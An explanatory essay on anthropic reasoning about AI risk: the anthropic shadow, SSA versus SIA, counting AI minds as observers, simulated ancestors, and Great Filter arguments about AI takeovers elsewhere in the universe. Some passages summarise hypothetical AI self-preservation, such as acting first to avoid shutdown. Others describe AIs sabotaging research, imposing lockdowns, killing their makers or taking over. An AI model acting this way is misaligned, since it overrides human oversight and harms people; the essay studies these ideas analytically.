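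Will Howard changed his mind in a similar way while discussing Thomas's paper. In his game, Jack draws balls from a jar and puts each one back, and a red ball kills him. After many rounds, he must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 percent chance of death. Every Jack who gets that far has seen no red balls, so Howard first thought that Jacks who trusted their record would draw again even when the jar was dangerous. He then simulated the game and found that trusting the record was the best strategy. Jacks with dangerous jars rarely survive long enough to make the wrong choice. If half the jars are 1 percent red and half are 29 percent red, then out of 1,000 Jacks, about 409 with a safer jar would survive 20 draws, compared with about 0.5 on average with a dangerous one.

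### Reasoning you would not want to use

Christopher King, writing on LessWrong in 2023, argued that the anthropic shadow is reflectively inconsistent, meaning that an agent who thought about its own future reasoning would not want to reason that way. One of his critics proposed a good test, in which a player faces up to two rounds of Russian roulette with one bullet, without knowing how many chambers the gun has. The critic held that a player who survives the first round learns only that the gun has more than one chamber.

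Suppose the gun is equally likely to have two chambers or six, and the player spins it before each round. Surviving both rounds wins $100, and stopping after the first wins $69. Before starting, the player can calculate that planning to play both rounds is worth about $47.20 on average, compared with $46 for planning to stop after one. After surviving the first round, a player who learns nothing from it still thinks the two guns are equally likely. This player puts the chance of surviving again at 67 percent, values the second round at less than $69, and stops, abandoning the better plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. A player who treats survival as evidence about the gun puts the chance at 71 percent and continues as planned.

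King's own argument is more abstract. He supposes that an agent never dies but becomes a ghost that feels nothing and affects nothing. Each of its choices leads to the same results as if it had died, so an agent that cares only about results should choose the same way in both cases. But the ghost never stops existing, so formally there is no selection effect to correct. The correction would then depend on whether we describe the end of the game as death or as powerless existence. Another commenter objected that what the ghost felt would matter a great deal, since an afterlife could be pleasant or terrible. King replied that he defines this state as beginning only once all experience has ended.

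A third exchange shows that survivors can still have reason to worry. Suppose you die if two coins both land heads on the same throw, and at first you don't know whether either coin can land heads. After several throws, you have seen each land heads about half the time, but never together. You should put the risk on the next throw at about 1 in 4, although you have survived every throw so far. King agreed, but pointed out that the calculation would be the same if two heads won you a diamond, so this is ordinary reasoning from partial evidence. The nuclear close calls are evidence of the same kind, and you can find them alarming without accepting the anthropic shadow.

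### When the shadow comes back

The other defence Crisford considers is that there may be many inhabited planets. If there are enough, somebody will exist at our stage of history whether catastrophes are common or rare, so the fact that somebody does is no longer evidence that catastrophes are rare.

Critics of the anthropic shadow often suspect that it follows from SSA and that switching to SIA would avoid it. Jessica Taylor also expected this until, in 2023, she worked through a Cold War example. She supposed that there is one inhabited planet, with a 50 percent chance of a cold war and, independently, a 50 percent chance that the latent risk of nuclear extinction is high rather than low. If a cold war happens, the chance of extinction is 99 percent when the risk is high and 10 percent when it is low. One billion people live before the time of the war, and another billion live afterwards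 unless there has been an extinction.

Now suppose you find that you live after a cold war. You must be in either a high-risk world that survived or a low-risk world that survived. The two started out equally likely, and their chances of survival were 1 percent and 90 percent. Both contain two billion people, half of them living after the war, so reasoning as if you were a random one of those people favours neither world. The odds are therefore 90 to 1 in favour of low risk, and the probability of high risk is 1.1 percent. SIA gives the same answer. Before you learned that the war was over, the two rules gave different probabilities of high risk, 50 percent under SSA and about 44 percent under SIA. Their final answers differ only if the worlds that remain possible have different populations.

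Trammell, an economist, made the same point with an example in the discussion of Thomas's paper. In the example, the risk of extinction at the end of each year is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and both are equally likely at first. One person is alive each year, and you find yourself in the second year. Anyone who thought that survival was no evidence would still say there is a 50 percent chance that the risk is 1 in 2.

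| Set-up | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| One planet, which lasts two years at most | 36% | 36% |
| One planet, which lasts three years at most | 40% | 36% |
| Two planets, which last two years at most | 39% | 36% |
| Endless planets, which last two years at most | 41% | 36% |
| The same, counting only people in the second year | 50% | 36% |

The figures for two planets come from Lukas Finnveden, who gave them as a case where the anthropic shadow returns. The last two rows use the same arithmetic. If the reference class includes everyone who ever lives, survival is evidence of lower risk under SSA, even with endless planets. Trammell argued that the remaining gap between the two rules comes from the Doomsday argument, which favours worlds with fewer people, and is not an anthropic shadow.

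The full shadow appears only in the last row, where the reference class contains only people at the same point in history. Crisford had reached the same conclusion, and he thinks this class is arbitrary. It is also unclear how to apply it to aliens, since "the same point" could mean 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began or 100,000 years after somebody first used language. Bostrom himself considers an anthropic argument weaker if its conclusion depends heavily on the choice of reference class, and he rejects the Doomsday argument on those grounds. Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow, which Bostrom helped to introduce, has the same flaw. A commenter suggested to Taylor that the class could include only people who live after the invention of nuclear weapons. She called this an odd choice, because people who used it would learn from any future cold war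 but not from the last one.

### Other planets and lucky ones

The blogger Scott Alexander raised a harder objection in the discussion of Thomas's paper. Perhaps 99.9 percent of planets can't support life. It is still unsurprising that we live on one that can, because we couldn't have found ourselves anywhere else. This reasoning stops us from overestimating how common habitable planets are, and Alexander asked why it shouldn't also stop us from underestimating how common disasters are.

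Trammell answered that our survival is evidence both that Earth has a suitable atmosphere and that it has few deadly supervolcanoes. We can't conclude that other planets are equally hospitable, but we don't need to know about them to estimate the risk on this one. Alexander found the exchange helpful and came to distinguish the claim that the shadow is obviously real from the weaker claim that it might be real under some strange assumptions about reference classes.

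Both sides appeal to the fine-tuning of the physical constants, which seem to be set just right for life. Some people see those constants as evidence of God, and others reply that there may be many universes, most of them lifeless. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* compares the constants to our narrow escapes from nuclear war and argues that the existence of many other worlds would likewise undercut the inference from those escapes to a stable nuclear peace. Crisford uses the comparison against the shadow. If existence were never surprising, as the shadow's defenders sometimes suggest, the constants would not need explaining and could not be evidence for many universes either. For anyone who accepts Trammell's answer, other worlds are irrelevant, because the evidence is that this world survived, not merely that some world did.

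Turchin defends the shadow by questioning how many safe planets there are. He accepts that a random observer is more likely to live on a planet from a safe group than on one from a dangerous group of the same size. But suppose there are 10,000 dangerous planets, of which 1 percent survive, and only 10 safe planets, all of which survive. That leaves 100 dangerous planets with observers and 10 safe ones, so most observers live on dangerous planets that happened to survive. Every habitable planet may also share some minimum level of danger. Comets may have brought Earth's water, and an asteroid cleared the way for mammals, so a planet without impacts might never have produced observers. Turchin adds that the conditions that help life spread could also make disasters more common. He concedes that these arguments don't support the shadow in extreme cases, such as vacuum decay every 10,000 years.

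The example with 10,000 planets is correct, but Thomas could accept every number in it. The odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of living on a dangerous planet. Survival, counted at its full weight as evidence, shifts them by a factor of 100 towards the safe planets, which leaves 10 to 1 in favour of danger. The observers remain pessimistic because they started with strong reasons for pessimism, and no selection effect has weakened their evidence.

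Turchin does bring the selection effect back by counting only "qualified observers", people who understand the anthropic shadow. He thinks they have existed for only about 50 years. Since almost all of them live at about the same point in history, this class works much like the one in the last row of the table and has the same weakness.

People who fear AI can accept his argument about the planets and still keep most of their worry, without appealing to the anthropic shadow. Suppose someone has good arguments for thinking that a 10 percent risk from each dangerous technology is ten times as likely as a 1 percent risk. After humanity has survived ten such technologies, this person should still think the higher risk nearly four times as likely, even taking that record at face value.

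## What follows if AI minds are counted

If successor AIs count as observers, a takeover that kills every human may still leave observers to look back on it, and most of the anthropic shadow disappears. But anyone who reasons as if they were randomly selected from all observers then has to explain why they are human. This is harder to explain the more minds an AI civilization would contain.

In the example of the 1,000 planets, each planet with observers has so far counted once, however many minds it had. Suppose instead that each mind counts once, and that a planet where only AI remains has many AI minds for every person on a planet that still has people. As before, people survive half of all takeovers, and successor AI remains after 90 percent of the rest. The problem then grows quickly with the number of AI minds. The table shows how strongly a human whose planet has had no takeover should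 favour a takeover risk of 1 percent over one of 50 percent.

| AI minds per person | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 5.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 1,000 | 81 times | 2.0 times |
| No limit | 99 times | 2.0 times |

With 1,000 AI minds per person, humans with a clean record make up 18 percent of all observers if the takeover risk is 1 percent, but only 0.2 percent if it is 50 percent. You are one of those humans, so SSA favours the lower risk by a factor of 81. This is the product of a factor of 1.5 from the clean record and a factor of 54 from being human. Taken at face value, the record would favour the lower risk by a factor of only 2. Someone who counted AI minds in order to take the record at face value therefore ends up with far stronger evidence against takeovers than that, without having learned anything about AI.

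### Pereira's argument

Pereira applies this reasoning to our own future. If superintelligent AI is going to fill the future with conscious minds, we are very unusual observers, so he thinks this probably won't happen.

He first has to account for animals, because humans are a tiny minority of the conscious creatures on Earth, and a random observer or observer-moment would almost certainly not be human. He therefore weights minds by how much conscious experience they have, a rule he calls the Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption. He compares this to the surface of the Earth, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans. The weighting also avoids a sudden jump from no weight to full weight, since a creature with a trace of consciousness gets only a trace of weight.

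By "superintelligent" he means an AI that exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse, a definition he takes from the philosopher David Chalmers. The argument has three premises:

1. If we create one such AI, then we or other AIs will create many.
2. If there are many, their experience will dominate the total across all space and time.
3. By the weighted rule, it probably does not dominate.

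Pereira concludes that we will probably not create one. The argument doesn't show what would stop us. We might destroy ourselves first, or the technology might be much harder than people imagine. The obstacle would have to be common, because the argument covers every civilization in the universe. Pereira thinks the argument also makes human-level AI somewhat less likely, just as learning that a road is less than 100 miles long lowers the probability that it is at least 10 miles long.

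Pereira says only "probably", but his rule can give much more extreme results. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that superintelligent AI will come, and suppose that if it does, it will have a million times as much experience as all of humanity. Under his rule, once you take into account that you are human, you should be 99.99 percent sure that it won't come.

The weighting is weak support for this conclusion. Nobody has a workable measure of how much experience a mind contains. Pereira suggests something like Φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness, but he admits it is an open question whether humans outweigh the other animals. He also introduces the weighting because humans would otherwise be untypical among animals, so it is not independent evidence that they will be typical among machines.

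### Other ways to explain being human

Pereira considers the possibility that there might be only a few superintelligent AIs, but replies that even a few might outlast humanity and so eventually dominate. He also thinks that a single AI that kept enlarging itself would dominate as much as many AIs would, which follows from weighting minds by size. If each mind counted once instead, one enormous AI would be one observer among billions of humans, and being human would not be surprising.

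Or AI might fill the future without being conscious. An online post about the puzzle treats being human as only slight evidence for this, and suggests it is more likely that such reasoning can't predict a civilization's future from the inside. But for anyone who does reason as a random observer, the inference is again very strong. One reading of the evidence, described earlier, gave language models a 0.793 probability of being conscious. Suppose successor AI starts with the same probability, the risk of a takeover is 50 percent, and there are 1,000 AI minds per person on the planets where only AI remains. Under SSA, being human would then far outweigh the evidence from experiments on workspaces and introspection, lowering the probability that successor AI is conscious to about 1 percent.

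This explanation also brings back the shadow, because if observers have to be conscious and successor AI is not, Q falls from 0.95 to 0.5 in the running example. Anyone who counts AI minds as observers to remove the shadow, and then reasons as a random observer, gets strong evidence that those minds are not observers.

The reference class could also be wrong. If the correct one contains only humans, finding yourself human would not be surprising, however many AI minds there were.

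The observation "I am human" fits all of these explanations, but they imply very different risks from AI. Superintelligent AI can't take over if it never comes, but if it comes and isn't conscious, it could still kill everyone, and being human would be no evidence that it won't. If the observation is evidence at all, it is evidence against a universe full of conscious AI minds, including one in which people and AI get on well.

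### What SIA changes

SIA cancels the inference. Suppose 100 billion humans ever live, 10<sup>20</sup> AI systems follow them, and you think those systems are as likely to be conscious as not. Under SSA, you are a billion times as likely to be human if they are not conscious, so you should be almost certain that they aren't. Under SIA, you first favour consciousness by a factor of a billion, because it would mean a billion times as many observers. Finding that you are human then brings you back to even odds. The SIA column in the table stays at 2.0 for the same reason.

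*An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (Pereira, 2020) discusses Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA, the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally plausible theories. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between the theories. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

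In the 2020 paper, Pereira suggests avoiding this by reasoning as if every equally plausible outcome exists somewhere. If a coin toss decides how many people to create, we should reason as if both results happen in different places, and the answer matches SIA's. But some questions have the same answer everywhere. In his example, either every world with at least 60 billion people ends up with 120 billion in total, or every such world ends up with 1,200 billion. Someone who learns they are the 60 billionth person should then favour the smaller total by ten to one, as under SSA. Whether a given kind of computer is conscious presumably also has the same answer everywhere, so on this view being human would still be evidence against such computers being conscious.

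The self-indication assumption (SIA) leads to a less presumptuous conclusion about AI than about the two theories of physics, because its preference for theories on which AI is conscious disappears once you take into account that you are human. But SIA still favors theories on which more observers have evidence like yours. This matters if successor AI simulates people, because the simulated people could have such evidence.

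### Simulated ancestors

A successor AI might run simulations of the world before the takeover, perhaps to study how its history could have gone. The simulated people would have human memories, and their history books would contain no AI takeover. If they are conscious, a takeover could result in many observers whose evidence is just like ours.

Suppose that on each planet where only AI remains, it runs ten such simulations, each with as many people as a real planet.

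| | Risk of 1% | Risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Real populations with no takeover in their past | 990 | 500 |
| Simulated populations that see no takeover | 45 | 2,250 |
| Total with evidence like ours | 1,035 | 2,750 |

SIA favours hypotheses under which more observers have your evidence. With the simulations included, a clean record therefore favours the 50 percent risk over the 1 percent risk by a factor of 2.7, whereas without them it favoured the 1 percent risk by a factor of 2. It takes only three simulations per planet to change which risk the record favours.

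SSA gives a different answer because it depends on the share of observers who have your evidence. If each AI population is the same size as a human one, that share is 99 percent at the lower risk and 85 percent at the higher. The record still favours the lower risk, by a factor of about 1.2. If the reference class contains only observers with exactly your evidence, the record favours neither risk. But if you knew the risk was 50 percent, you should be 82 percent confident that you are in a simulation and that a takeover has already happened outside it.

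Simulations could also explain why you are human. Pereira considers this a way his first premise could fail, because simulated people would add to the total human experience and use computing power that would otherwise run superintelligent AIs. He doubts that it would be enough. A modern PC can emulate a computer from the 1980s but not one as powerful as itself, and a computer that simulated its own universe in full would have to simulate itself doing so, without end. Simulated worlds must therefore be simpler or slower than the world that runs them. Simulating people in detail and little else would take less computing power, but Pereira thinks those people would have an impoverished existence and sees no reason to suppose that we are among them.

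These limits rule out a perfect copy of the universe, but they are less of an obstacle to three convincing histories of one planet, run by machines that might control the energy of a whole solar system. It is harder to say whether successor AI would choose to run them, and existing evidence can't settle that.

### Could the future be delaying AI now?

Karlin expects a catastrophe to delay AI because worlds that survive AI's arrival would contain so many observers. In the May 2025 crosspost of his essay, he expects this catastrophe before the early 2030s. He thinks it could be a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, or an act of bioterrorism linked to AI, which might create a worldwide taboo against AI. His intuition is that a conventional war would delay advanced AI by perhaps five years and a nuclear war by several decades. The conventional war would have to come before AI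 does much to speed up its own development, because after that the loss of human researchers and investment would matter less.

The argument depends on the simulations, or something like them. Without them, hardly any observers in a world with a long and crowded future live as early as you do. SSA therefore makes such a world less likely, and SIA only cancels that reduction. Karlin counts the simulations, and he writes that even people who die in the catastrophe could be simulated later, so the selection effect would not protect any particular person.

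If successor AIs count as observers, most of the reason to expect a delay disappears. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 planets have a war that delays AI and go on to build it safely. On the other 900, a takeover kills everyone, and AI remains on 810. If only humans count, every planet with a long future has had a war. If AI minds count and their futures contain as many observers, only 100 of the 910 planets with long futures have had one, or 11 percent, compared with 10 percent of all planets. The AI could also simulate its ancestors, creating many observers who remember a world without a delay. Karlin concedes that there would be no reason to expect these catastrophes if most worlds that keep conscious observers built AI without delay.

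Miller and Turchin accept that quantum immortality is probably true. This is the view that the universe constantly branches and you only ever experience branches in which you are alive. In their thought experiment, you guess the tenth digit of π before going to sleep, and seven coins are then tossed. You wake up only if your guess was right or all seven coins landed heads. The chance of a right guess is 1 in 10 and the chance of seven heads is 1 in 128, so if you wake up, you should think it about 93 percent likely that you guessed right. But if you are certain to wake up, it seems you should already be that confident before going to sleep, even though guessing a digit does nothing to make the guess correct.

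The coins are different, because some branches do contain seven heads. Miller and Turchin think surviving AI could be like either case. If AI is easy to make safe, that is true in every branch, just as the digit of π is the same in every branch. If it is dangerous, people survive only in lucky branches, such as those where a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips. They call the idea that we might already see signs of such luck the "future anthropic shadow", since the original anthropic shadow concerns past risks. They admit that they haven't proved the idea and that it is not clear how a future event could affect what people observe now. They also mention that the chip maker Nvidia seemed on course to produce 3 million of its leading AI chips in 2024, which doesn't fit the idea.

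Counting AI minds changes this version less than it changes Karlin's, because this one requires you in particular to survive. A branch full of conscious machines meets that requirement only if one of them contains a copy of you.

The commenter who objected that Karlin's essay implies a kind of magical protection also argued that it merely renames a miracle. In the commenter's view, nobody would take seriously a claim that a God-given psychic power protects civilization from extinction, but the claim becomes respectable once it mentions the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption. Another commenter replied that we can already observe one such miracle, because life on Earth has survived 4 billion years of asteroids, supervolcanoes and a changing Sun. The first commenter answered that selection explains this no better than divine intervention does.

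That answer goes too far. If there are many planets, selection does explain why everyone who looks back finds an unbroken history, and the explanation doesn't require any asteroid to change course. But it gives no reason to expect the next asteroid to miss. That would require the number of future observers to affect the present, which is the part that looks like a miracle. A war over Taiwan would not be much evidence for such an effect either. Karlin cites a forecast of 13 percent for a war between the United States and China before 2035. If the war happened, even a theory that had predicted it with certainty would become less than 8 times as likely, and there are plenty of ordinary reasons why the war might happen.

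### An AI that counts itself

An AI could also apply the Doomsday argument to itself. The forum post *How will an AGI/ASI treat its position in the sequence of observers* points out that if the number of AI systems keeps growing exponentially, an AI alive today is extremely early in the sequence of AIs. An AI that reasoned as if it were a random member of that sequence would conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the total number of AIs ever to exist will be less than 20 times the number so far.

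The predicted date of doom depends on the reference class. Suppose a million AI minds have existed so far and the total doubles every year. If an AI counts only AIs, the total will pass 20 million in a little over four years, so the AI should be 95 percent sure that growth will have stopped by then. If it also counts the 60 billion humans in Bostrom's example, the 95 percent limit rises to 1.2 trillion minds, which the total would reach in about 20 years. Under SIA, the AI has no special reason to expect doom.

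The author worries about how the AI would act on such a conclusion. An AI that wanted to survive might act first because it expected humans to shut it down, or try to stop other AIs from using up the remaining places in the sequence. A well-meaning AI that counted humans too might predict human extinction and impose lockdowns or sabotage AI research to prevent it. The author multiplies a series of rough guesses to estimate the added risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, and warns that this could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

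The post also raises a worry about SIA that seems mistaken. It suggests that if there is even a minute chance that microbes are conscious, an AI using SIA would conclude from their enormous numbers that they are, and might then put their welfare ahead of ours. But the AI knows that it isn't a microbe. As with the chimpanzees in the earlier example, the extra weight SIA gives to a theory with conscious microbes is cancelled by the low chance, under that theory, of not being one.

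### Changing the class, or doing without one

Bostrom requires a conclusion to hold across a wide range of reference classes. Crisford used this requirement against the anthropic shadow, but it also counts against Pereira's argument, whose conclusion follows only if the reference class includes conscious AI as well as humans. Some bad arguments still meet the requirement. Lacki (2021) points out in *The Noonday Argument* that solipsism, the belief that you are the only conscious being, meets it easily.

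His calculation is the same as Pereira's, with other people in place of AIs. It starts with a one in a billion chance that solipsism is true, in which case you were certain to be you. If all of the roughly 109 billion people born so far were conscious, SSA makes the chance of being you 1 in 109 billion. Being you therefore raises the probability of solipsism to about 99 percent. The result holds whether the reference class is all humans, all vertebrates or all possible observers, and fails only for classes about as narrow as yourself at this moment. Counting observer-moments makes the problem worse, because the existence of your own past and future selves becomes unlikely too. If this is a reason to reject the reasoning about other people, it is hard to see why we should trust it about machines.

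Lacki traces the problem to mixing two kinds of fact. "Humans exist" is a fact about the world, while "I am one of them" is a fact about your place in it. He argues that a fact of the second kind can't by itself be evidence for one theory of the world over another. His example is whether fish are conscious, assuming that there are 100 fish for every human. On one theory, the world has 8 billion conscious humans and no conscious fish. On the other, it has the same 8 billion humans and 800 billion conscious fish. Both theories predict that 8 billion people will find that they are human, so finding this out doesn't help decide between them. Being human would count against conscious fish only if the fish somehow took the place of conscious humans, and no physical process makes them do so.

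The same applies to successor AI. Whether or not it is conscious, the same humans live before it exists and notice that they are human. On Lacki's account, the fact that we are human therefore doesn't support Pereira's argument.

His method has a problem of its own. He found that its simplest form favoured theories with more observers whatever a person happened to observe, because with enough observers somebody was bound to observe it. To fix this, he gives each theory a set of weights for the different observers you might be, and updates them as you learn more about your position. Those weights amount to a reference class in which observers count to different degrees, so he has made the class easier to manage but has not eliminated it.

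In 2006, the statistician Radford Neal proposed a method that uses no reference class. You take everything you remember, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, and ask how likely each theory makes it that somebody with exactly those memories exists somewhere. Extra AI minds make no difference, because none of them would have your memories unless it was simulating you. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reject this method because it is as presumptuous as SIA. In their example, Alice has spent her whole life in a jail cell and starts with a very open mind about how easily life arises. Neal's method makes her 99.9 percent sure, from her own existence alone, that life arises on more than 1 in 1,000 suitable planets.

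Brewer and colleagues add a second step, in which Alice exists and is also a random draw from a class. They argue that the choice of class makes no real difference, provided the class is large enough for the question. Suppose Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the sizes of countries. If her class is everyone in Wales and the United States, her birth is evidence that a large share of the class is Welsh. If her class is everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, her birth is evidence that a large share of the class is British and that a large share of the British are Welsh. The two results don't conflict, because they are about different proportions.

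Pereira's question can't be avoided by using a reference class of only humans, because estimating what share of conscious minds is human requires a class that includes AI. Brewer and colleagues describe being human as only weak evidence that humans are a large share of all conscious minds. If every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely to begin with, being human raises the probability that humans are the majority from 50 to 75 percent. But the same calculation lowers the probability that humans are less than 1 percent of conscious minds from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Being human is therefore strong evidence against humans being a tiny minority, which they would be if conscious AI spread through the galaxy. Their method also retains the factor behind the Doomsday argument.

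They reply to complaints about such results with the example of Monaco. A person born there who knew nothing about other countries would think it 75 percent likely that Monaco has more people than the United States. The method misleads this person, but it misleads few people overall, because few are born in Monaco. Early humans who reasoned this way would likewise have bet against a world of 8 billion people. If conscious AI does come in great numbers, everyone now alive would be among the few observers the method misleads, and we would have no way to tell.

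Burock rejects the reference class altogether. If an observer is anything that updates a record of its own state from what it senses, the class has to include simple AIs and even car navigation systems. If an observer needs something more, such as inner experience, then nobody can identify or count observers from outside, and no theory of physics predicts how many there will be. In his example, two robots are lost in a library, and one finds a map marked "You are here", stores its position and walks out. An ordinary program can therefore use the kind of information about itself that is supposed to make observers special.

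Burock argues that the strength of the evidence depends on how the sample came about. If a forest contains one pack of either 5 or 10 wolves, and somebody promised to show you a wolf, seeing one is no evidence about the size of the pack. One can adapt this to AI by supposing that the forest contains 5 wolves and perhaps also 5 million foxes. If you were promised a wolf, seeing one is no evidence about the foxes. If you were promised an animal chosen at random, seeing a wolf is very strong evidence that there are no foxes. Pereira's argument treats being human like seeing a wolf in the random case, and Lacki's treats it like seeing the promised wolf. Burock adds that a language model with sensors could replace the person in any of these puzzles without changing the logic.

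## AI takeovers elsewhere in the universe

No AI has taken over the Earth, so every estimate of how often takeovers happen has been a guess or an assumption. But if other civilizations have built AI, some may have lost control of it long ago, and machines spreading between the stars should be easy to detect. The night sky is therefore the only place where we might already find evidence of an AI takeover. Astronomers have searched for about 60 years and found no sign of one, or of any other civilization.

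In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that at least one step from dead matter to a civilization that spreads across space must be very improbable, because we see no such civilization. This Great Filter may be behind us, for example at the origin of life, or ahead of us, in which case something stops nearly every civilization like ours from spreading.

### Why an expanding AI can't be the filter

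Gregory Lewis argued that AI is a poor candidate for a filter ahead of us in a forum post, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012), and again on his own website in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). He took the idea from Hanson, who had written in brackets that the disaster ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". An AI that destroys its makers and then gathers resources for its own ends is itself a lasting, expanding civilization. If this usually happened to civilizations at our stage, and there were many of them, we would see their AIs spreading, or the AIs would have reached us and we would not be here. Lewis concludes that such takeovers can't explain why we see no other civilizations.

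The common beliefs that the Great Filter is ahead of us and that AI is the main danger therefore conflict. If the filter is ahead, many civilizations must reach our stage without leaving expanding AIs behind, so the more confident you are that it is ahead, the less you should think of AI as the main danger. If you are confident that AI is the main danger, you should instead think that most of the filter is behind us and that few civilizations get this far.

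The silence limits the number of civilizations multiplied by the risk each one faces, not the risk alone. Suppose 1,000 other civilizations reached our stage near enough and early enough for us to see what became of them. If each had a 1 percent chance of losing control to an AI that expands, the chance of an empty sky would be about 1 in 23,000. But if there were only a 1 percent chance that even one other civilization existed, the risk could be 50 percent and the chance of an empty sky would still be more than 99 percent. Lewis allows for this, writing that a planet might have a 1 in a googol chance of producing intelligent life, which might then have only a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the arrival of powerful AI.

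A more recent forum post, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, treats the same silence as reassuring. It argues that if an AI could take over here, the same has probably happened in countless other places, with effects we could see. Since we see none, it concludes that something probably stops technology from growing that far. One commenter replied that this argument deserves no weight, because a civilization that kept control of its AI would probably want to expand too, and we see none of those either. If AIs that take over and civilizations that keep control are equally likely to expand, the sky would look the same whether 1 percent or 99 percent of civilizations lose control. So the silence is evidence about takeovers in particular only if an AI that has taken over is more likely to expand than a civilization that has kept control.

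### Garrett's hypothesis

AI may end civilizations without spreading into space itself. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) proposes that AI typically ends technical civilizations within 100 to 200 years, before they can settle other planets. Early on, rival groups would give AI control of their weapons, and its fast decisions could turn a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Later, a superintelligent AI might decide that its makers used too much energy and space, and release a virus to kill them. A civilization on several planets could survive a disaster on one of them, but Garrett expects AI to develop much faster than space travel.

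He tests this with the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilizations in our galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time. With the optimistic values that astronomers often use, a new one appears about once a century. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, there are only one or two at a time, and it's no surprise that nobody has heard them. If each lasted a million years, there would be 10,000 at a time.

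The hypothesis explains the lack of radio signals better than it explains the lack of machines. Garrett writes that a civilization of machines would be especially well suited to exploring space. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) argues that even if the window of 100 to 200 years applies to the makers, searches should also find the machines that replace them. One reader found it illogical that AI would help its makers with space travel but never do any exploring itself.

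Garrett's own figures make the difficulty worse. At one new civilization per century, our galaxy would have produced 50 million over five billion years. If one in a million had left behind an AI that spread from star to star, we would expect 50 such AIs. Even at 1 percent of the speed of light, an AI could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, so most would have had plenty of time. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) makes a similar point about spacecraft that build copies of themselves. If civilizations die out only after they have such probes, their extinction can't explain the silence, because the probes would keep operating.

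Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, suggests that civilizations die out because they have too few children, and that their machines, which were only ever tools, stop working when nobody is left to use them. He infers that machines never become conscious, since otherwise we would see them colonizing the universe. That doesn't follow, because a machine could spread without being conscious, or be conscious and have no wish to spread. His explanation also has the same weakness as Garrett's, because it has to hold for almost every civilization.

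If Garrett is right, most AI catastrophes elsewhere leave no observers, human-like or artificial. The survival probability Q is then close to 0 even if AI minds count as observers. The sky would be just as silent if nobody else had ever existed, so we can't tell from the silence whether other civilizations were destroyed by AI or never existed.

### An AI that arrives just behind its own light

The first commenter under Lewis's 2012 post asked what would happen if an AI expanded at nearly the speed of light. We couldn't see the AI leave home until the light from its departure reached us, and a fast enough AI would arrive soon afterwards. If it set out from a million light years away, we would have about 9 million years of warning if it travelled at 10 percent of the speed of light, a million years at 50 percent, and about 1,000 years at 99.9 percent.

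A civilization can see the AI coming only if it is alive during those 1,000 years. Before then there is nothing to see, and afterwards the AI has put the planet to other uses, so no new civilization evolves there. In the commenter's view, every civilization could be expanding in this way and we would still see nothing, because we can exist only in a region that none of them has reached. The blog post *Existential Threats* (2023) calls this survivorship bias and warns that an expanding civilization could still reach us.

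Other commenters objected that the speed would have to be implausibly close to that of light. They also doubted that a probe could survive collisions with gas and dust, or slow down when it arrived. The engineering is hard to settle, but the speed needn't be so extreme. The physicist S. Jay Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, derives the chance that a civilization on an untouched planet can see at least one expanding civilization:

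Chance of seeing one = 1 − (1 − h)<sup>1/v³ − 1</sup>

Here h is the share of the universe that expanding civilizations have already taken, and v is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Light could have reached us by now from a limited region of space and time. An AI that started in the nearer part of this region, which makes up v³ of the whole, would already be here, so we can see only an AI that started in the rest. The rest is seven eighths of the region at half the speed of light, but only 3 percent at 99 percent of the speed of light.

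Suppose there are 1,000 places where a civilization like ours would have appeared by now, and that expanding AIs took half of them first.

| Speed of expansion, as a share of light speed | Places already taken | Untouched civilizations that see an AI | Untouched civilizations with an empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 496 | 4 |
| 70% | 500 | 367 | 133 |
| 90% | 500 | 114 | 386 |
| 99% | 500 | 10 | 490 |

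If AI takeovers spread at 90 percent of the speed of light, more than three quarters of the remaining civilizations see an empty sky even when half of the universe has been taken over. If they spread at half the speed of light, nearly all of the remaining civilizations see one approaching.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. One of their reasons is that we seem to have arrived very early. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most civilizations should arise long after ours, unless expanding ones soon fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising. We don't see any expanding civilizations, which is strong evidence against their expanding at less than about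 a third of the speed of light. If they expand faster, those close enough for us to see "would be here now instead of us". The model doesn't specify whether the expanders are living creatures, their obedient machines, or AIs that killed their makers.

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) points out that this explanation puts us in an unusual region, which is in tension with the principle that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. The paper suggests that anyone who accepts the explanation should search for aliens in very distant regions instead of nearby.

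### How common takeovers could be

The silence is still evidence even if expansion is fast. Another commenter on Lewis's post pointed out that if fast expansion were common, few untouched planets would remain this late in the history of the universe, and most civilizations with empty skies would have lived long before us. Colonization would have prevented our observations as surely as a visible wave of machines would. The fact that our own galaxy is untouched is therefore also evidence, and Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, uses it to limit how often expanding civilizations can appear.

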